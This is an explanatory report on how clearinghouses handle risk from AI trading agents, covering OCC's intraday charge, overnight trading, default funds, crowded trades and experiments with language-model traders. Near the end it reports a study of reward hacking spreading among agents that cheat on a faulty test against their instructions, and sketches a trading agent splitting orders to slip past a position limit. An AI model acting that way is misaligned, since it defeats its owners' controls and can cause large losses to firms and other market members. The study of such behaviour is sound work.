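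The market operator trade[XYZ], which runs on Hyperliquid's technology, now has an additional automated backstop that takes over failing positions. According to trade[XYZ]'s *Liquidation Mechanics*, the backstop should make auto-deleveraging much less likely for the assets it covers. Traders still use high leverage, and exchanges liquidated more than $2.56 billion of positions on 30 January 2026.

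In 2022 the crypto exchange FTX asked the CFTC for permission to run a similar system in the United States. It would have cleared leveraged trades directly for customers, with automatic liquidation instead of brokers and margin calls. The plan ended when FTX collapsed that November. FTX had used customers' collateral for other purposes, which automatic liquidation could not have prevented.

Regulators have since allowed parts of the idea. On 29 May 2026 the CFTC approved a bitcoin perpetual on the exchange Kalshi and issued guidance on round-the-clock trading and clearing, according to Lowenstein Sandler (2026). Some US clearinghouses already deal directly with small investors, but they hold collateral covering the full value of each contract, as FindKnowDo's *CFTC Staff Seeks Comment on Direct Clearing by Retail Participants* explains.

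The National Futures Association (NFA), the industry's self-regulator, opposed removing brokers. It argued that brokers protect customers and reduce financial risk, and that regulators should not remove them without clear authority from Congress (NFA, 2026). Its members include brokers, but the events at Binance support part of its case, since customers there had nobody between them and the liquidation software.

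On 3 December 2026 the CFTC proposed common rules for direct clearing. Cryptured's *CFTC proposes rules for direct retail derivatives clearing* (2026) reports that a clearinghouse would have to hold enough money to cover the largest possible loss on each directly cleared position and could not lend to the trader. Small investors could be clearing members but would still place trades through a broker. The clearinghouse could not use their deposits to cover another member's losses. It could continue to clear leveraged trades for brokers.

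The proposal, which is not final, is nearly the opposite of FTX's plan. Full funding removes the need for automatic liquidation because the deposit already covers the largest possible loss. It also rules out many trades. Someone who sells bitcoin futures has no maximum loss, so the clearinghouse could not accept that position directly unless the contract capped the loss.

An AI agent trading under these rules could lose its owner's whole deposit but could not leave a debt for anyone else. It could still disrupt a thinly traded market, though it would need far more money than at an exchange offering 125 times leverage.

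## The Options Clearing Corporation's 2025 intraday charge: margin for risk taken within the day

Clearinghouses usually calculate initial margin from the positions a trader holds at the end of the day. A trader who starts and ends the day with no positions may post little or no margin for a large position held in between. The Options Clearing Corporation (OCC), the clearinghouse for US listed options, designed a charge to narrow this gap, which the SEC approved in April 2025. The charge suits firms that take similar risks every day, but it gives much less protection on the first day an AI trading agent does something new.

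### A $15 million loss with no margin behind it

Suppose an agent finishes Monday with no positions, so its owner owes no initial margin on Tuesday morning. At 10:00 a.m. the agent buys $500 million of futures. The price falls 3% in the early afternoon, and the agent sells everything by 3:00 p.m.

| Time | Position | Loss so far | Initial margin held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday evening | $0 | $0 | $0 |
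| Tuesday, 10:00 a.m. | $500m | $0 | $0 |
| Tuesday, 1:00 p.m. | $485m | $15m | $0 |
| Tuesday, 3:00 p.m. | $0 | $15m | $0 |

If the agent had held the position on Monday evening, the simple formula, with daily volatility of 1.5% and a two-day close-out period, would have required:

$500 million × 0.015 × 2.33 × √2 ≈ $24.7 million

That would have covered the $15 million loss with almost $10 million to spare. The owner still owes the $15 million, and the clearinghouse collects it as variation margin at the next settlement. But if the owner has only $5 million, its clearing member must pay the other $10 million. If the owner is itself a clearing member, the loss goes directly to the default fund, because there is no initial margin to absorb it.

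A default at 1:00 p.m. could be worse, because the clearinghouse would take on $485 million of futures in a falling market with no collateral to cover further losses.

The usual remedy is an intraday margin call, a demand for more collateral between regular collections, but the clearinghouse can make one only if it knows the position exists.

### What clearinghouses could see in 2012

Clark and McPartland of the Chicago Fed asked four clearing organisations how they dealt with high-speed traders. They found that the answer depended largely on how many trading venues each organisation served (*How Do Clearing Organizations Control the Risks of High Speed Trading?*, 2012).

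The futures clearinghouses generally served a single exchange and could calculate members' exposures almost in real time. Clearinghouses for shares and options took trades from many venues, some of which sent their data continuously and others only once a day. If a firm bought 1,000 contracts on one venue and sold them on another, its net position was zero. A clearinghouse with data from only the first venue would show a position of 1,000, and one with data from neither would have no record of either trade.

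Some clearinghouses calculated margin on each client's position separately, but the trade data did not always show whether a trade opened a new position or closed an old one. So they had to wait for members to report their open positions, which happened once or sometimes twice a day.

Most of the four clearinghouses had no special procedures for high-speed firms, though one held weekly meetings to review their trading. Another was considering a tool to compare a member's current positions with its past ones and flag anything unusual. Its staff pointed out that the tool could not block a trade, because only an exchange can do that. A clearinghouse receives a trade only after the two parties have made it.

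Under its 2025 charge, OCC also compares a member's current trading with its past trading. Clearinghouses now receive data much faster than in 2012, but they still can't stop an order.

### Options that expire before the evening calculation

An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell something at a fixed price, and it expires on a set date. Listed options in the United States traditionally expired once a month. In 2005 the exchange operator Cboe began listing options on the S&P 500 index that expired every Friday. It added Monday and Wednesday expirations in 2016 and Tuesday and Thursday expirations in 2022, so on any trading day traders can now buy an S&P 500 option that expires that day. Traders call these 0DTE options, for "zero days to expiration".

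OCC calculates margin overnight from end-of-day positions and collects it the next morning. A same-day option bought at 10:00 a.m. has expired by the time the calculation runs, so the margin requirement never includes it.

Same-day options have become a large part of the market. According to the SEC's *Order Granting Approval of Proposed Rule Change* (2025), OCC's average daily volume doubled between 2018 and 2022 to more than 40 million contracts. In a sample from 2023, same-day options reached 40% of daily volume on some expiration dates. By February 2025, they made up half of all trading in S&P 500 options, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Advisor Perspectives. OCC cleared 15.3 billion contracts of all kinds in 2025, up from 12 billion in 2024 (OCC's *A Message from Leadership*).

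OCC could already make an intraday call for more collateral when a member's losses passed 50% of the account's margin charges. But it measured those losses only on positions the member held at the start of the day. In the example, the agent started Tuesday with no positions, so OCC's system would have shown a loss of zero all day.

### How the charge and the midday call work

The Intraday Risk Charge is an addition to each member's daily margin. Every 20 minutes, OCC's system estimates how much a member's current portfolio has raised its risk above the previous night's figure. OCC takes the highest increase between 11:00 a.m. and 12:30 p.m. Chicago time each day and averages these peaks over a calendar month:

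charge for March = sum of February's daily peaks ÷ number of business days in February

OCC's staff check the peaks first, because the system can register harmless events as new risk. For example, when two members merge and one transfers its positions to the other, the receiving account appears to have taken on much more risk.

The charge is an average of the member's daily peaks, so it falls short on any day when the peak is above average. If a member's peaks over three days are $10 million, $25 million and $40 million, the charge is $25 million, and on the third day OCC is $15 million short of the amount its own model calculates.

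A margin call is meant to cover the largest excesses. At about noon, OCC compares each member's risk increase with the previous month's peaks. It calculates this benchmark separately from the charge, using peaks from almost the whole trading day. If the noon figure is more than three standard deviations above the average peak, an OCC officer can call for the difference between the noon figure and the charge. OCC generally makes no call below $500,000, the smallest deposit a member can make to OCC's default fund. It normally releases the money the next business day.

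The trigger depends heavily on how steady a member's trading has been. Suppose two members both have an average peak of $20 million.

| | Steady member | Erratic member |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of daily peaks | $5m | $20m |
| Noon figure needed to trigger a call | Above $35m | Above $80m |

The erratic member can reach almost four times its usual peak without triggering a call. That reduces false alarms, but it also lets the least predictable firms go furthest above their usual peaks before a call.

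OCC tested the rule on data from September 2023 to September 2024. According to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 3 to Proposed Rule Change* (2025), the rule would have produced about 1,024 possible calls, averaging $27 million. That is nearly four per trading day, so a call caused by a runaway agent could easily look routine. The test estimates the frequency and size of possible calls, but not how much of a real default the money would have covered.

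An OCC officer can decide against a margin call if it might worsen a market panic or push a member into default, but must record the reason. As with NSCC's waivers, members may come to expect leniency on the worst days.

### The trading firms' objections

OCC first proposed the charge in July 2024, and much of the industry opposed it. Some of the strongest complaints came from executing brokers, which carry out trades for clients and then transfer the trades to the clients' own clearing members, often at the end of the day. Until then, the trades stay in the broker's account. The brokers argued that OCC would collect margin twice on the same position, once from them and again from the clearing member that received it.

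Allen Greenberg of the broker Matrix Executions told Bloomberg that firms like his should be exempt because they were "just executing trades and passing them on". The Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), a trade group, suggested that if such a broker failed, OCC could send its trades to the clearing members they were meant for.

OCC answered convincingly that it often would not know which member a trade was meant for, and that the member could refuse the trade, especially after a default. Until another firm accepts the trade, the broker is responsible for it. An exemption would also make trading through exempt firms cheaper, and an agent's owner could avoid the charge by choosing one.

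OCC did make concessions in January 2025.

| | July 2024 proposal | January 2025 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Time of day used for the charge | 12:30 a.m. to 3:15 p.m. | 11:00 a.m. to 12:30 p.m. |
| Average extra margin, all members | $1.97bn | $1.10bn |
| Part paid by execution-only members | $39.4m | $23.4m |
| Margin calls | Whenever a member passed the trigger | At about noon, with senior approval for any others |
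| Start date | Within 120 days of approval | September 2025 |

The shorter window cut the charge by 44%, even though members' trading was no safer. OCC wanted to give members a predictable deadline for hedging or passing on their trades. That is reasonable for a broker whose positions belong to someone else, but the shorter window leaves OCC with less margin against risks that peak in the morning or late afternoon. The charge is also small, adding less than 1.1% to total margin on average.

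Market makers worried about who would pay. OCC bills the clearing member, which decides how to divide the cost among its clients. Suppose one client's agent causes a member's entire $20 million charge. If the member splits the charge evenly among its ten clients, that client provides only $2 million. The other nine pay for risks they did not take, and the agent's owner has little reason to limit its risk-taking.

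SIFMA asked OCC for tools to identify the clients responsible for the charge. OCC pointed to a margin simulator it already offered and let its members decide how to divide the costs. The SEC agreed that this was up to the members. That may be right legally, but the charge would discourage reckless trading much more effectively if the client that caused it had to pay it.

SIFMA also wanted OCC to rerun its full margin calculation during the day, and later asked OCC to drop the charge within two years, once it had better technology. Rerunning the calculation would be better because it would measure today's risk directly, but SIFMA recognised that OCC might not yet have the systems to do it. The SEC approved the amended charge on 3 April 2025, noting that a rule can be lawful even if there are other reasonable ways to address the same risk.

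### The first day an agent behaves differently

Suppose OCC clears the earlier example's $500 million of futures and measures their risk with the simple formula. The agent never holds anything overnight, so the intraday charge is the only margin its owner posts.

| Agent's habit in the previous month | Charge already collected | Part of the $15m loss not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Bought $500m every day | $24.7m | $0 |
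| Bought $50m every day | $2.5m | $12.5m |
| Did not trade during the day | $0 | $15m |

The charge covers the full loss if the agent has always taken this much risk, but only a sixth of the loss if the agent suddenly multiplies its usual position by ten, as a malfunction might cause it to do.

The charge also responds slowly. If the agent goes back to $50 million the next day, one extreme day in a month of 21 days raises the average peak from $2.5 million to only about $3.5 million. OCC can increase a member's charge during the month if it finds that its margin is too low, but a risk committee must review the increase and the chief executive's office must approve it.

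OCC defended the monthly look-back by comparing it to NSCC's charge, which is based on the previous 100 days. A look-back makes sense for a trading desk whose staff and strategy change gradually. But the owner of an AI agent can replace its model or rewrite its instructions in an afternoon, and OCC's charge would still reflect the old agent's behaviour for weeks. NSCC's charge has the same weakness.

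The noon check gives better protection in this example. The agent bought at 10:00 a.m., so OCC would see a risk increase of $24.7 million at noon and could call for $22.2 million from the owner that usually bought $50 million. If the money arrived before the price fell, it would cover the loss. But if the agent bought at 12:30 p.m. and sold at 3:00 p.m., OCC would see nothing unusual at noon. OCC also monitors members through the afternoon, but one of its four most senior officers must approve any call it makes then.

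A check every 20 minutes would be far too slow for a failure like HanMag's, which used up the firm's capital in about a minute. The intraday charge can help with losses that build over hours, but the clearinghouse must already hold the money to cover faster ones.

The clearinghouse could have the margin in place beforehand by basing the charge on the positions an agent could take instead of those it took last month. If the agent's pre-trade controls allowed a position of up to $500 million, its owner would post $24.7 million every morning. This would be expensive for a firm that rarely came near its limit, but the firm could cut the cost by lowering the limit, which would also reduce the risk to everyone.

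### Prices every five minutes, calls at noon

In May 2025 OCC proposed a second change, to its margin calls for losses that have already happened. Under the plan, described in the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2025), OCC would calculate each member's gains and losses from its current positions instead of its start-of-day ones, and every five minutes instead of every 40.

The two kinds of margin call cover different risks, and OCC could make both on the same day. Suppose a member sells call options in the morning, promising to deliver shares at a fixed price, and the share price then jumps. The new loss-based margin call would cover the member's losses up to noon, and the margin call introduced with the intraday charge would cover its possible further losses.

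OCC tested the second change on data from February 2024 to January 2025.

| | Start-of-day positions | Current positions |
|---|---|---|
| Number of calls | 93 | 125 |
| Average call | $69.3m | $55.9m |
| Total called | $6.45bn | $6.99bn |

There would have been more calls, but they would have been smaller on average. Members would no longer face calls for losing positions they had already sold, but would face them for new losing positions they had built up.

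The SEC's *Order Granting Approval of Proposed Rule Change*, issued in August 2025, confirms that OCC's staff would still receive alerts only every 40 minutes, at least at first. Scheduled margin calls would stay at about noon. If a member passed the loss limit at 10:30 a.m. but recovered by noon, OCC would make no call. In the worked example, the price fell after noon, so the scheduled check would have come before the agent lost anything.

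A recovery by noon may also be luck. An agent that loses $15 million in the morning and wins it back by doubling its bet would avoid a loss-based call, even though it is now more dangerous. The separate call for increased risk might still apply, which is a good reason to have both calls.

OCC tied the change to Ovation, its new clearing system, and planned to introduce both by 30 June 2026. That date has probably slipped, since OCC's guide for firms testing the system, *Ovation External Testing Functionality* (2026), is dated 4 August. Until Ovation launches, OCC will keep running its current system, ENCORE (OCC's *Journey to Ovation*).

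### Trading while the banks are closed

A margin call is useful only if the member can pay it. In 2012, staff at the clearing organisations told Clark and McPartland that they wanted settlement banks to open whenever markets were open. Until then, they wanted a ban on releasing economic reports on bank holidays, so that prices would be less likely to jump when nobody could move cash.

Trading hours have since extended further beyond banking hours. On 6 December 2026, Nasdaq, NYSE Arca and other US exchanges extended share trading to 23 hours a day, five days a week (Hürriyet Daily News' *US stock markets launch overnight trading* (2026)). NSCC now clears trades from Sunday evening to Friday evening, according to Asset Servicing Times' *DTCC’s NSCC extends clearing hours to 24/5 model*.

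OCC's chief executive, Bolkovic (2026), in *The Future of U.S. Listed Options*, warned that margin payments still follow traditional business hours. The Federal Reserve plans to run Fedwire, its system for large payments between banks, 22 hours a day, six days a week, including weekday holidays, but not until 2028 or 2029. CME Group's incoming chief executive, Lynne Fitzpatrick, described banks' limited ability to move money on weekends as a key constraint on round-the-clock trading by institutions (Srinivasan (2026), in *Weekend banking access holding back institutional 24/7 trading*).

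When cash cannot move, a clearinghouse must collect it beforehand. Suppose a market trades through a weekend while payments stop for two days. If prices move as much on those days as on any other, the close-out period in the simple formula rises from two days to four. The margin on $100 million of futures then rises from $4.94 million to:

$100 million × 0.015 × 2.33 × √4 ≈ $6.99 million

That is 41% more collateral, and traders would have to post it every Friday whether or not anything happened.

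OCC already requires each member that trades options overnight to post extra money in advance, either $10 million or 10% of its net capital, whichever is less. A member with $60 million of net capital would post $6 million, covering less than half of the agent's $15 million loss. OCC can also call for more money before 9:00 a.m. if losses on new overnight positions are large enough and the member's whole portfolio is losing money, but the agent could have been trading for hours by then.

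The amounts at risk overnight are still small. Extended hours account for less than 1% of OCC's daily volume, and overnight trading made up 0.8% of US share trading between April and June 2026. But thin markets are easier to disrupt, and market makers may quote less at night. Agents can trade all night, when far fewer people are awake to notice a mistake or approve an unscheduled margin call.

Bolkovic hopes that tokenised assets, which exist as entries on a shared digital ledger, will let members deliver collateral at any hour. That would remove the delay in payment, but the collateral must also hold its value when it is needed. Binance's customers could post USDe at any time in October 2025, but Binance valued it at 65 cents on the dollar when they most needed collateral. Until clearinghouses have collateral that members can deliver at any hour and that reliably holds its value, they should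 set tighter position limits for agents overnight than during the day.

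## Experiments with language-model traders: would many agents fail together?

A default fund can usually absorb the failure of one or two large clearing members. More members could fail if firms across the market use AI trading agents that take the same positions. In experiments, language-model agents copied other traders less than humans did, but they made the same mistakes when they all received the same false information. None of these experiments included margin calls from a clearinghouse.

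### Five failures and a fund built for two

Suppose five clearing members each own $1 billion of the same stock-index futures. At the margin rate from the first worked example, each has posted $49.4 million. The price falls 15% during the close-out period, and none of the five can pay. Each loses $150 million, which leaves the clearinghouse about $100 million short per member after it uses that member's margin.

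The default fund holds $200 million. To keep the example simple, ignore the clearinghouse's own capital and the defaulters' contributions to the fund.

| Members that default | Total shortfall | Fund pays | Loss still to cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100m | $100m | $0 |
| 2 | $200m | $200m | $0 |
| 3 | $300m | $200m | $100m |
| 5 | $500m | $200m | $300m |

A fund of this size meets the Cover 2 standard, but five defaults leave $300 million unpaid. The clearinghouse would have to cover that by calling for cash from the remaining members, now five fewer, or by cutting the winners' gains.

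How often three or more members fail in the same year, exceeding the two failures that Cover 2 provides for, depends on whether the failures are connected. Suppose a clearinghouse has 20 members, each with a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If they fail independently, the chance of three or more failures in a year is about 0.1%. If they instead form four groups of five, and the members of each group use the same agent and always fail together, the average number of failures per year is still 0.2, but the chance of three or more rises to about 3.9%, nearly 40 times as high. Real firms fall somewhere between these extremes.

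The risk also depends on how the agents are spread across clearing members. A thousand identical agents at one member can cause only one default, though it may be a very large one. Cover 2 may not be enough when agents at different members fail together.

### Crowded trades

A trade is crowded when many firms hold similar positions. In *Crowded Trades*, the economist Albert Menkveld (2014) studies the danger this poses to clearinghouses. He starts from the fact that a clearinghouse cannot use one member's gain to cover another's loss, because it owes the gain to the winner. Its exposure is therefore the sum of all its members' losses.

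Suppose members A and B trade one share with each other, while C and D trade an unrelated share. Each trade typically gains or loses $10 million in a day. Now suppose C and D switch to the same share as A and B.

| | Different shares | Same share |
|---|---|---|
| Average total loss | $16.0m | $16.0m |
| Standard deviation of total loss | $8.5m | $12.1m |

The average does not change, but the total varies 41% more because both large losses now come on the same day. Ordinary margin would be the same in both cases because the clearinghouse calculates it for each member separately.

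Menkveld measures crowding with an index that compares the variability of the total loss with what it would be if all the members' trades depended on a single source of risk. The index is 100% in the second case and 71% in the first. He also proposes a different margin formula:

total margin = average total loss + 7 × standard deviation of total loss

The clearinghouse would divide this total among members according to how much each adds to it, so a member that joined a crowded trade would pay more than one with an equally risky but unusual position.

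He tested the idea on data from the European Multilateral Clearing Facility (EMCF), which cleared shares listed in Denmark, Finland and Sweden. The data cover 55 active members over 228 trading days in 2009 and 2010. The crowding index averaged 47% and margin was usually around €150 million, but two days stood out.

| Day in 2010 | Crowding index | Margin collected | Margin under Menkveld's formula |
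|---|---|---|---|
| 26 April, after poor results at Nokia | 72% | €495m | €644m |
| 10 May, after the Greek bailout announcement | 62% | €511m | €747m |

Menkveld scaled his formula so that both methods collected the same average amount over the whole period. The figures therefore show that EMCF's margin rose too little on the days when members' positions were most alike, but they don't prove that it was too low overall.

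The formula would also have shifted margin requirements between members. On the Nokia day, one member posted about €60 million but would have owed less than €10 million. Another, with about a fifth of its positions in Nokia, would have owed at least €80 million but posted less than half of that. Some members with crowded positions may have had hedges at other clearinghouses, but EMCF could not have used those hedges to cover a default.

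*Crowded Positions* (Menkveld, 2017), a later version of the research, estimates that crowding adds about one-third to a clearinghouse's exposure on turbulent days, when exposure is already high.

Crowding can also build within hours. *Central Counterparty Exposure in Stressed Markets* (Huang, Menkveld and Yu, 2019) tracked the same clearinghouse during the day. Ordinary changes in its exposure came almost entirely from members changing the size of their positions. In the 100 largest increases, crowding contributed 17% and more volatile prices another 13%. At the highest levels of exposure, the five largest contributors accounted for 47% of the total, compared with 28% normally.

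Nokia's shares fell about 15% within minutes of its results on 22 April 2010. Most of that day's increase in exposure came after the fall, as members built up larger Nokia positions during the afternoon. Margin based on the previous evening's positions would not have reflected this increase. The same weakness led the Options Clearing Corporation to add its intraday charge.

AI agents could crowd into a trade in the same way, but other traders would have to take the other side. The clearinghouse is in danger when the agents lose together, because the other traders' gains do not reduce its exposure.

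### What the latest stress test covers

The Bank of England's *2025 CCP Stress Test* (2025), the latest public test in Britain, covers the three UK clearinghouses: ICE Clear Europe, LCH and LME Clear. Its scenario is a global slowdown in which US shares fall 13% and oil falls 17% in two days, a 1-in-3,500 event by historical standards. The Bank tested each clearinghouse against the Cover 2 standard under this scenario.

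Every clearinghouse had enough prefunded money. The Bank then added the extra cost of closing out positions that were large relative to their markets, the problem that proved expensive at Nasdaq Clearing.

| Clearing service | Default fund used | With the cost of closing large positions |
|---|---|---|
| ICE Clear Europe, futures and options | 19% | 39% |
| LME Clear, base metals | 12% | 53% |
| LCH, foreign exchange | 0% | 16% |

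The Bank also tested larger groups of defaulters, including every member that was not a bank. None caused a larger loss than the two worst members did. This is good evidence that Cover 2 protects against more than two defaults when most of the defaulters are small or hold positions that gain in the crisis.

A group's test result depends on which side of the market it is on. None of the 18 non-bank members at LME Clear lost more than its own resources in the 2025 test. Nine did in the 2024 test, when metal prices moved the other way. A group of firms with similar agents could likewise look harmless in one test and cause heavy losses in the next.

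In its harshest tests, the Bank assumed up to five defaults, doubled the price changes and slowed the sale of the defaulters' positions. Under the original price changes, ICE Clear Europe's default fund ran out only when the test included at least three defaults and the cost of closing large positions. In some of the more extreme combinations, losses at ICE Clear Europe and LME Clear were too large even for cash calls to cover.

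The Bank also generated 50,000 scenarios from historical price changes and ran about 1,000 of the most severe through its own model. Fewer than ten used up the prefunded money at any UK clearinghouse.

These results are reassuring about large price changes, but they offer little evidence of how AI agents would behave. The Bank of England fixed members' positions as they stood on the evening of 26 March 2025, so nobody in the test could sell into a falling market or double a losing bet. It chose groups of defaulters by their exposure, type of business or risk of failure, and did not include a group that used similar trading software. The next public test is due in 2027.

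In November 2025, 38 clearinghouses jointly rehearsed the default of an imaginary firm that was a member of them all, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publish key observations and findings* (2026). The exercise was useful practice for a single firm's default, but it did not cover the different problem of several members failing at one clearinghouse.

### Do language models follow the crowd?

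People often buy because others are buying. To test whether language models do the same, Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, ran four models from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon through an experiment that other researchers had conducted with 32 finance professionals in London.

In the game, an asset is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader receives a private signal that is right 70% of the time and can see what earlier traders did. A simulated market maker raises the price after a purchase and lowers it after a sale. A trader herds if it follows the majority of earlier traders regardless of its own signal.

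| | Finance professionals | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that followed the private signal | 46% to 51% | 61% to 97% |
| Decisions that ignored the private signal | About 20% | 0% to 9% |

The ranges cover two versions of the game. When the models did ignore their signals, they traded against the crowd.

This independence was partly a mistake. Suppose earlier purchases have raised the price to 80, which implies an 80% chance that the asset is worth 100. A trader who then receives a good signal should value it at:

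100 × (0.7 × 0.8) ÷ (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) ≈ 90

The trader should buy. A model that ignores the earlier purchases values the asset at 70, based on the signal alone, and sells. The models calculated the value this way in nearly two-thirds of their explanations.

In one version of the game, following the crowd was sometimes the most profitable choice, but the models never did it. When the researchers told them exactly when following the crowd would be profitable, they herded in 47% of decisions, and their expected earnings roughly quadrupled. Telling a model only to act as a profit-maximising professional trader made little difference. A firm could therefore create herding by training its agents on what has been profitable, even if it never tells them to copy anyone.

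In another test, more worrying for a clearinghouse, the researchers changed the colours of the signals so that red meant good news and green meant bad. The instructions explained this clearly, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision wrong, buying on bad news and selling on good. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet was hardly affected. If many firms had used the older model, their agents would all have made the same mistake without copying one another.

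Other laboratory markets also suggest that language models trade more calmly than people but more like one another. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), the agents usually kept prices close to the asset's underlying value in a type of experiment where people tend to produce bubbles and crashes. The agents' final wealth also varied less than people's, which suggests they used similar strategies.

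### Similar reasoning, true and false information

Agents can take the same position without watching each other if they reason in the same way. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested for this by giving seven language models the same 64 market situations, which varied in prices, trends and analysts' opinions.

The researchers first removed the part of each order that responded to the gap between the share's price and its fair value, because all competent traders should buy when a share is clearly too cheap. They then measured how similar the models' remaining behaviour was. Pairs of models that scored higher on general tests of knowledge and reasoning behaved more alike. Whether two models came from the same company made no clear difference.

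If this pattern holds in real markets, buying models from several companies would give less protection than it seems to. The evidence is still thin. The 21 pairs came from only seven models, and each model appears in six pairs, so one unusual model could affect much of the result.

The following formula shows why similarity matters. It gives the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the agents' average action:

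variance of the average = (1 − correlation) × variance of one agent ÷ number of agents + correlation × variance of one agent

The first part shrinks as the number of agents grows, because individual errors cancel out, while the second part stays the same. Ross and colleagues estimated a variance of 0.021 for one model, about 0.010 of which would remain however many models were added.

| Number of agents | Variance if agents were independent | Variance if they were as similar as the models tested |
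|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0210 | 0.0210 |
| 10 | 0.0021 | 0.0111 |
| 100 | 0.0002 | 0.0101 |

With 100 independent agents, the errors almost disappear. With 100 similar ones, about half the variance remains.

Similar behaviour can help a market when the agents are right. The researchers simulated trading in a single share whose fair value jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. As they replaced more of the traders who bought and sold at random with agents that all used the same model, the price stayed closer to fair value. When all the traders were agents, the average gap was about $1.33 to $2.10, depending on the model.

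The result reversed when each agent read eight false comments in every round claiming that the fair-value estimate was 25% to 30% too high. The average pricing error rose to five to seven times its level with random traders alone. The share of orders that moved the price towards fair value fell from 100% under neutral comments to 68% for a Gemini model, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

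This was close to a worst case. Every agent saw the same message in every round, no comment contradicted it, and the comments included instructions to trade on the lower estimate. Real traders use many sources, and some would profit by betting against the mistake. The experiment doesn't show that greater capability made the market less stable, because the researchers tested only three models this way, one at a time.

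Even so, the experiment suggests how a false news story could cause several defaults. If agents at five clearing members believed the story and sold the same futures, they would push the price down and then all lose money when it recovered. Better margin on each member would reduce the damage, but it would not make the five failures more independent.

Better models don't necessarily produce better markets, either. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) reports that the smallest of three models tested produced the most efficient and most human-like trading, though the study was not designed to isolate the effect of model size. It also found that prices could settle above the competitive level without collusion, which makes real collusion harder to detect.

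### Following instructions into losses

Agents can also end up with the same position because of their instructions. Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, built a simulated stock market and used a few sentences of ordinary text to give agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o different roles. Some looked for cheap shares, others followed price trends, and others acted as market makers.

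The agents understood the market and followed their written instructions, even when doing so lost them money. Lopez-Lira concluded that they aim to follow instructions accurately and do not pursue profit unless told to. This makes agents more predictable for a firm, but a bad instruction may keep producing losses until a person changes it.

In two of the simulations, eight agents spent 15 rounds trading a share with a fair value of $28. The price rose towards fair value when it started at $14, but stayed far above it when it started at $56.

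This may reflect the mix of agents more than language models in general. Two of the eight were told to be optimistic about the price, and none were told to be pessimistic. In the example prompt that Lopez-Lira published, agents also could not sell shares they did not own, so those that thought the price was too high had limited ability to push it down.

The same prompt barred agents from borrowing, so the simulation has no unpaid debts. With borrowed money, an agent that kept to a losing strategy could run out of collateral long before the price returned to fair value.

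### Six models with real money

In October 2025 the research firm Nof1 ran a contest called Alpha Arena, in which language models traded cryptocurrencies with real money. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, each model had $10,000 to trade on Hyperliquid without human intervention. Hyperliquid's leverage and automatic liquidation made the contest much closer to a real margin system than the laboratory experiments were.

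The contest began on 18 October, eight days after the crypto crash, and lasted 17 days, as Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* reports. The models received prices and other market data but no news. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the final balances.

| Model | Final balance | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
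| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

Jiemian reports that GPT-5 lost more than 62%. Either way, the six models together lost about 30% of their money in less than three weeks. All six finished with money left, so none left an unpaid debt.

The final balances don't show whether the four models that lost heavily in the same market made the same bets. One might have lost by betting on rising prices and another by betting on falling ones. Nof1 warned that the early results "may be the result of luck" and promised more statistical rigour in future rounds, according to Asianet Newsable's *Alibaba's Qwen3 Max Tops Crypto Trading Challenge Against Five AI Models*. The $10,000 accounts were also far too small to move prices or endanger other traders.

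A later live test ran newer models for six weeks. The University of Hong Kong (HKU) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2 used relatively high leverage and had larger falls in value during the test. Kimi K2.5 managed risk more carefully and earned the highest return, while GPT-5.4 kept its positions small.

These differences are mildly encouraging for a clearinghouse. Even if several agents bet in the same direction, those with less leverage would survive a price fall that wiped out the others, so fewer members might default at once. But the firms that own the agents would probably set the leverage themselves, and competition could push them all to raise it.

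### Can cheating spread between agents?

Agents that work together can also learn bad habits from each other, such as reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is judged. Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem. One of the tests that checked the answers was faulty, and an agent could pass it only by cheating, which its instructions prohibited. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code that failed the test.

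In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. When agents saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly all the cheats, 34% of the agents who saw them still cheated.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Vaid planted one cheater in each network. The share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%.

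Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw that a cheat had been accepted. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules.

Something similar could happen among trading agents at one firm. Suppose an agent's instructions limit it to a total of $10 million of futures, but the firm's software checks only the size of each order. The agent sends five $9 million orders, and the shared trading record marks them all as accepted. Other agents that read the record could learn that the software does not enforce the limit. If they did the same, the firm's position could grow far beyond what its managers intended.

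The results carry over less well to agents at different firms, because competing firms rarely share their records and a market price does not reveal how another agent got past a control. The study therefore supports the risk of a much larger loss at one clearing member more strongly than the risk of several members defaulting at once. Cheating could still spread between firms if they used agents from the same outside supplier and those agents shared a memory. Vaid tested only programming problems, and the agents had no money to lose.

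Vaid's agents readily copied each other, while Hansen and Lee's mostly ignored what other traders had done, probably because the two groups saw different kinds of information. Vaid's agents could see a teammate's code, which showed them how to pass a test that honest work could not pass. Hansen and Lee's agents saw a record of other traders' purchases and sales, and had to work out what it implied about the asset's value.

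### Shared positions matter more than copying

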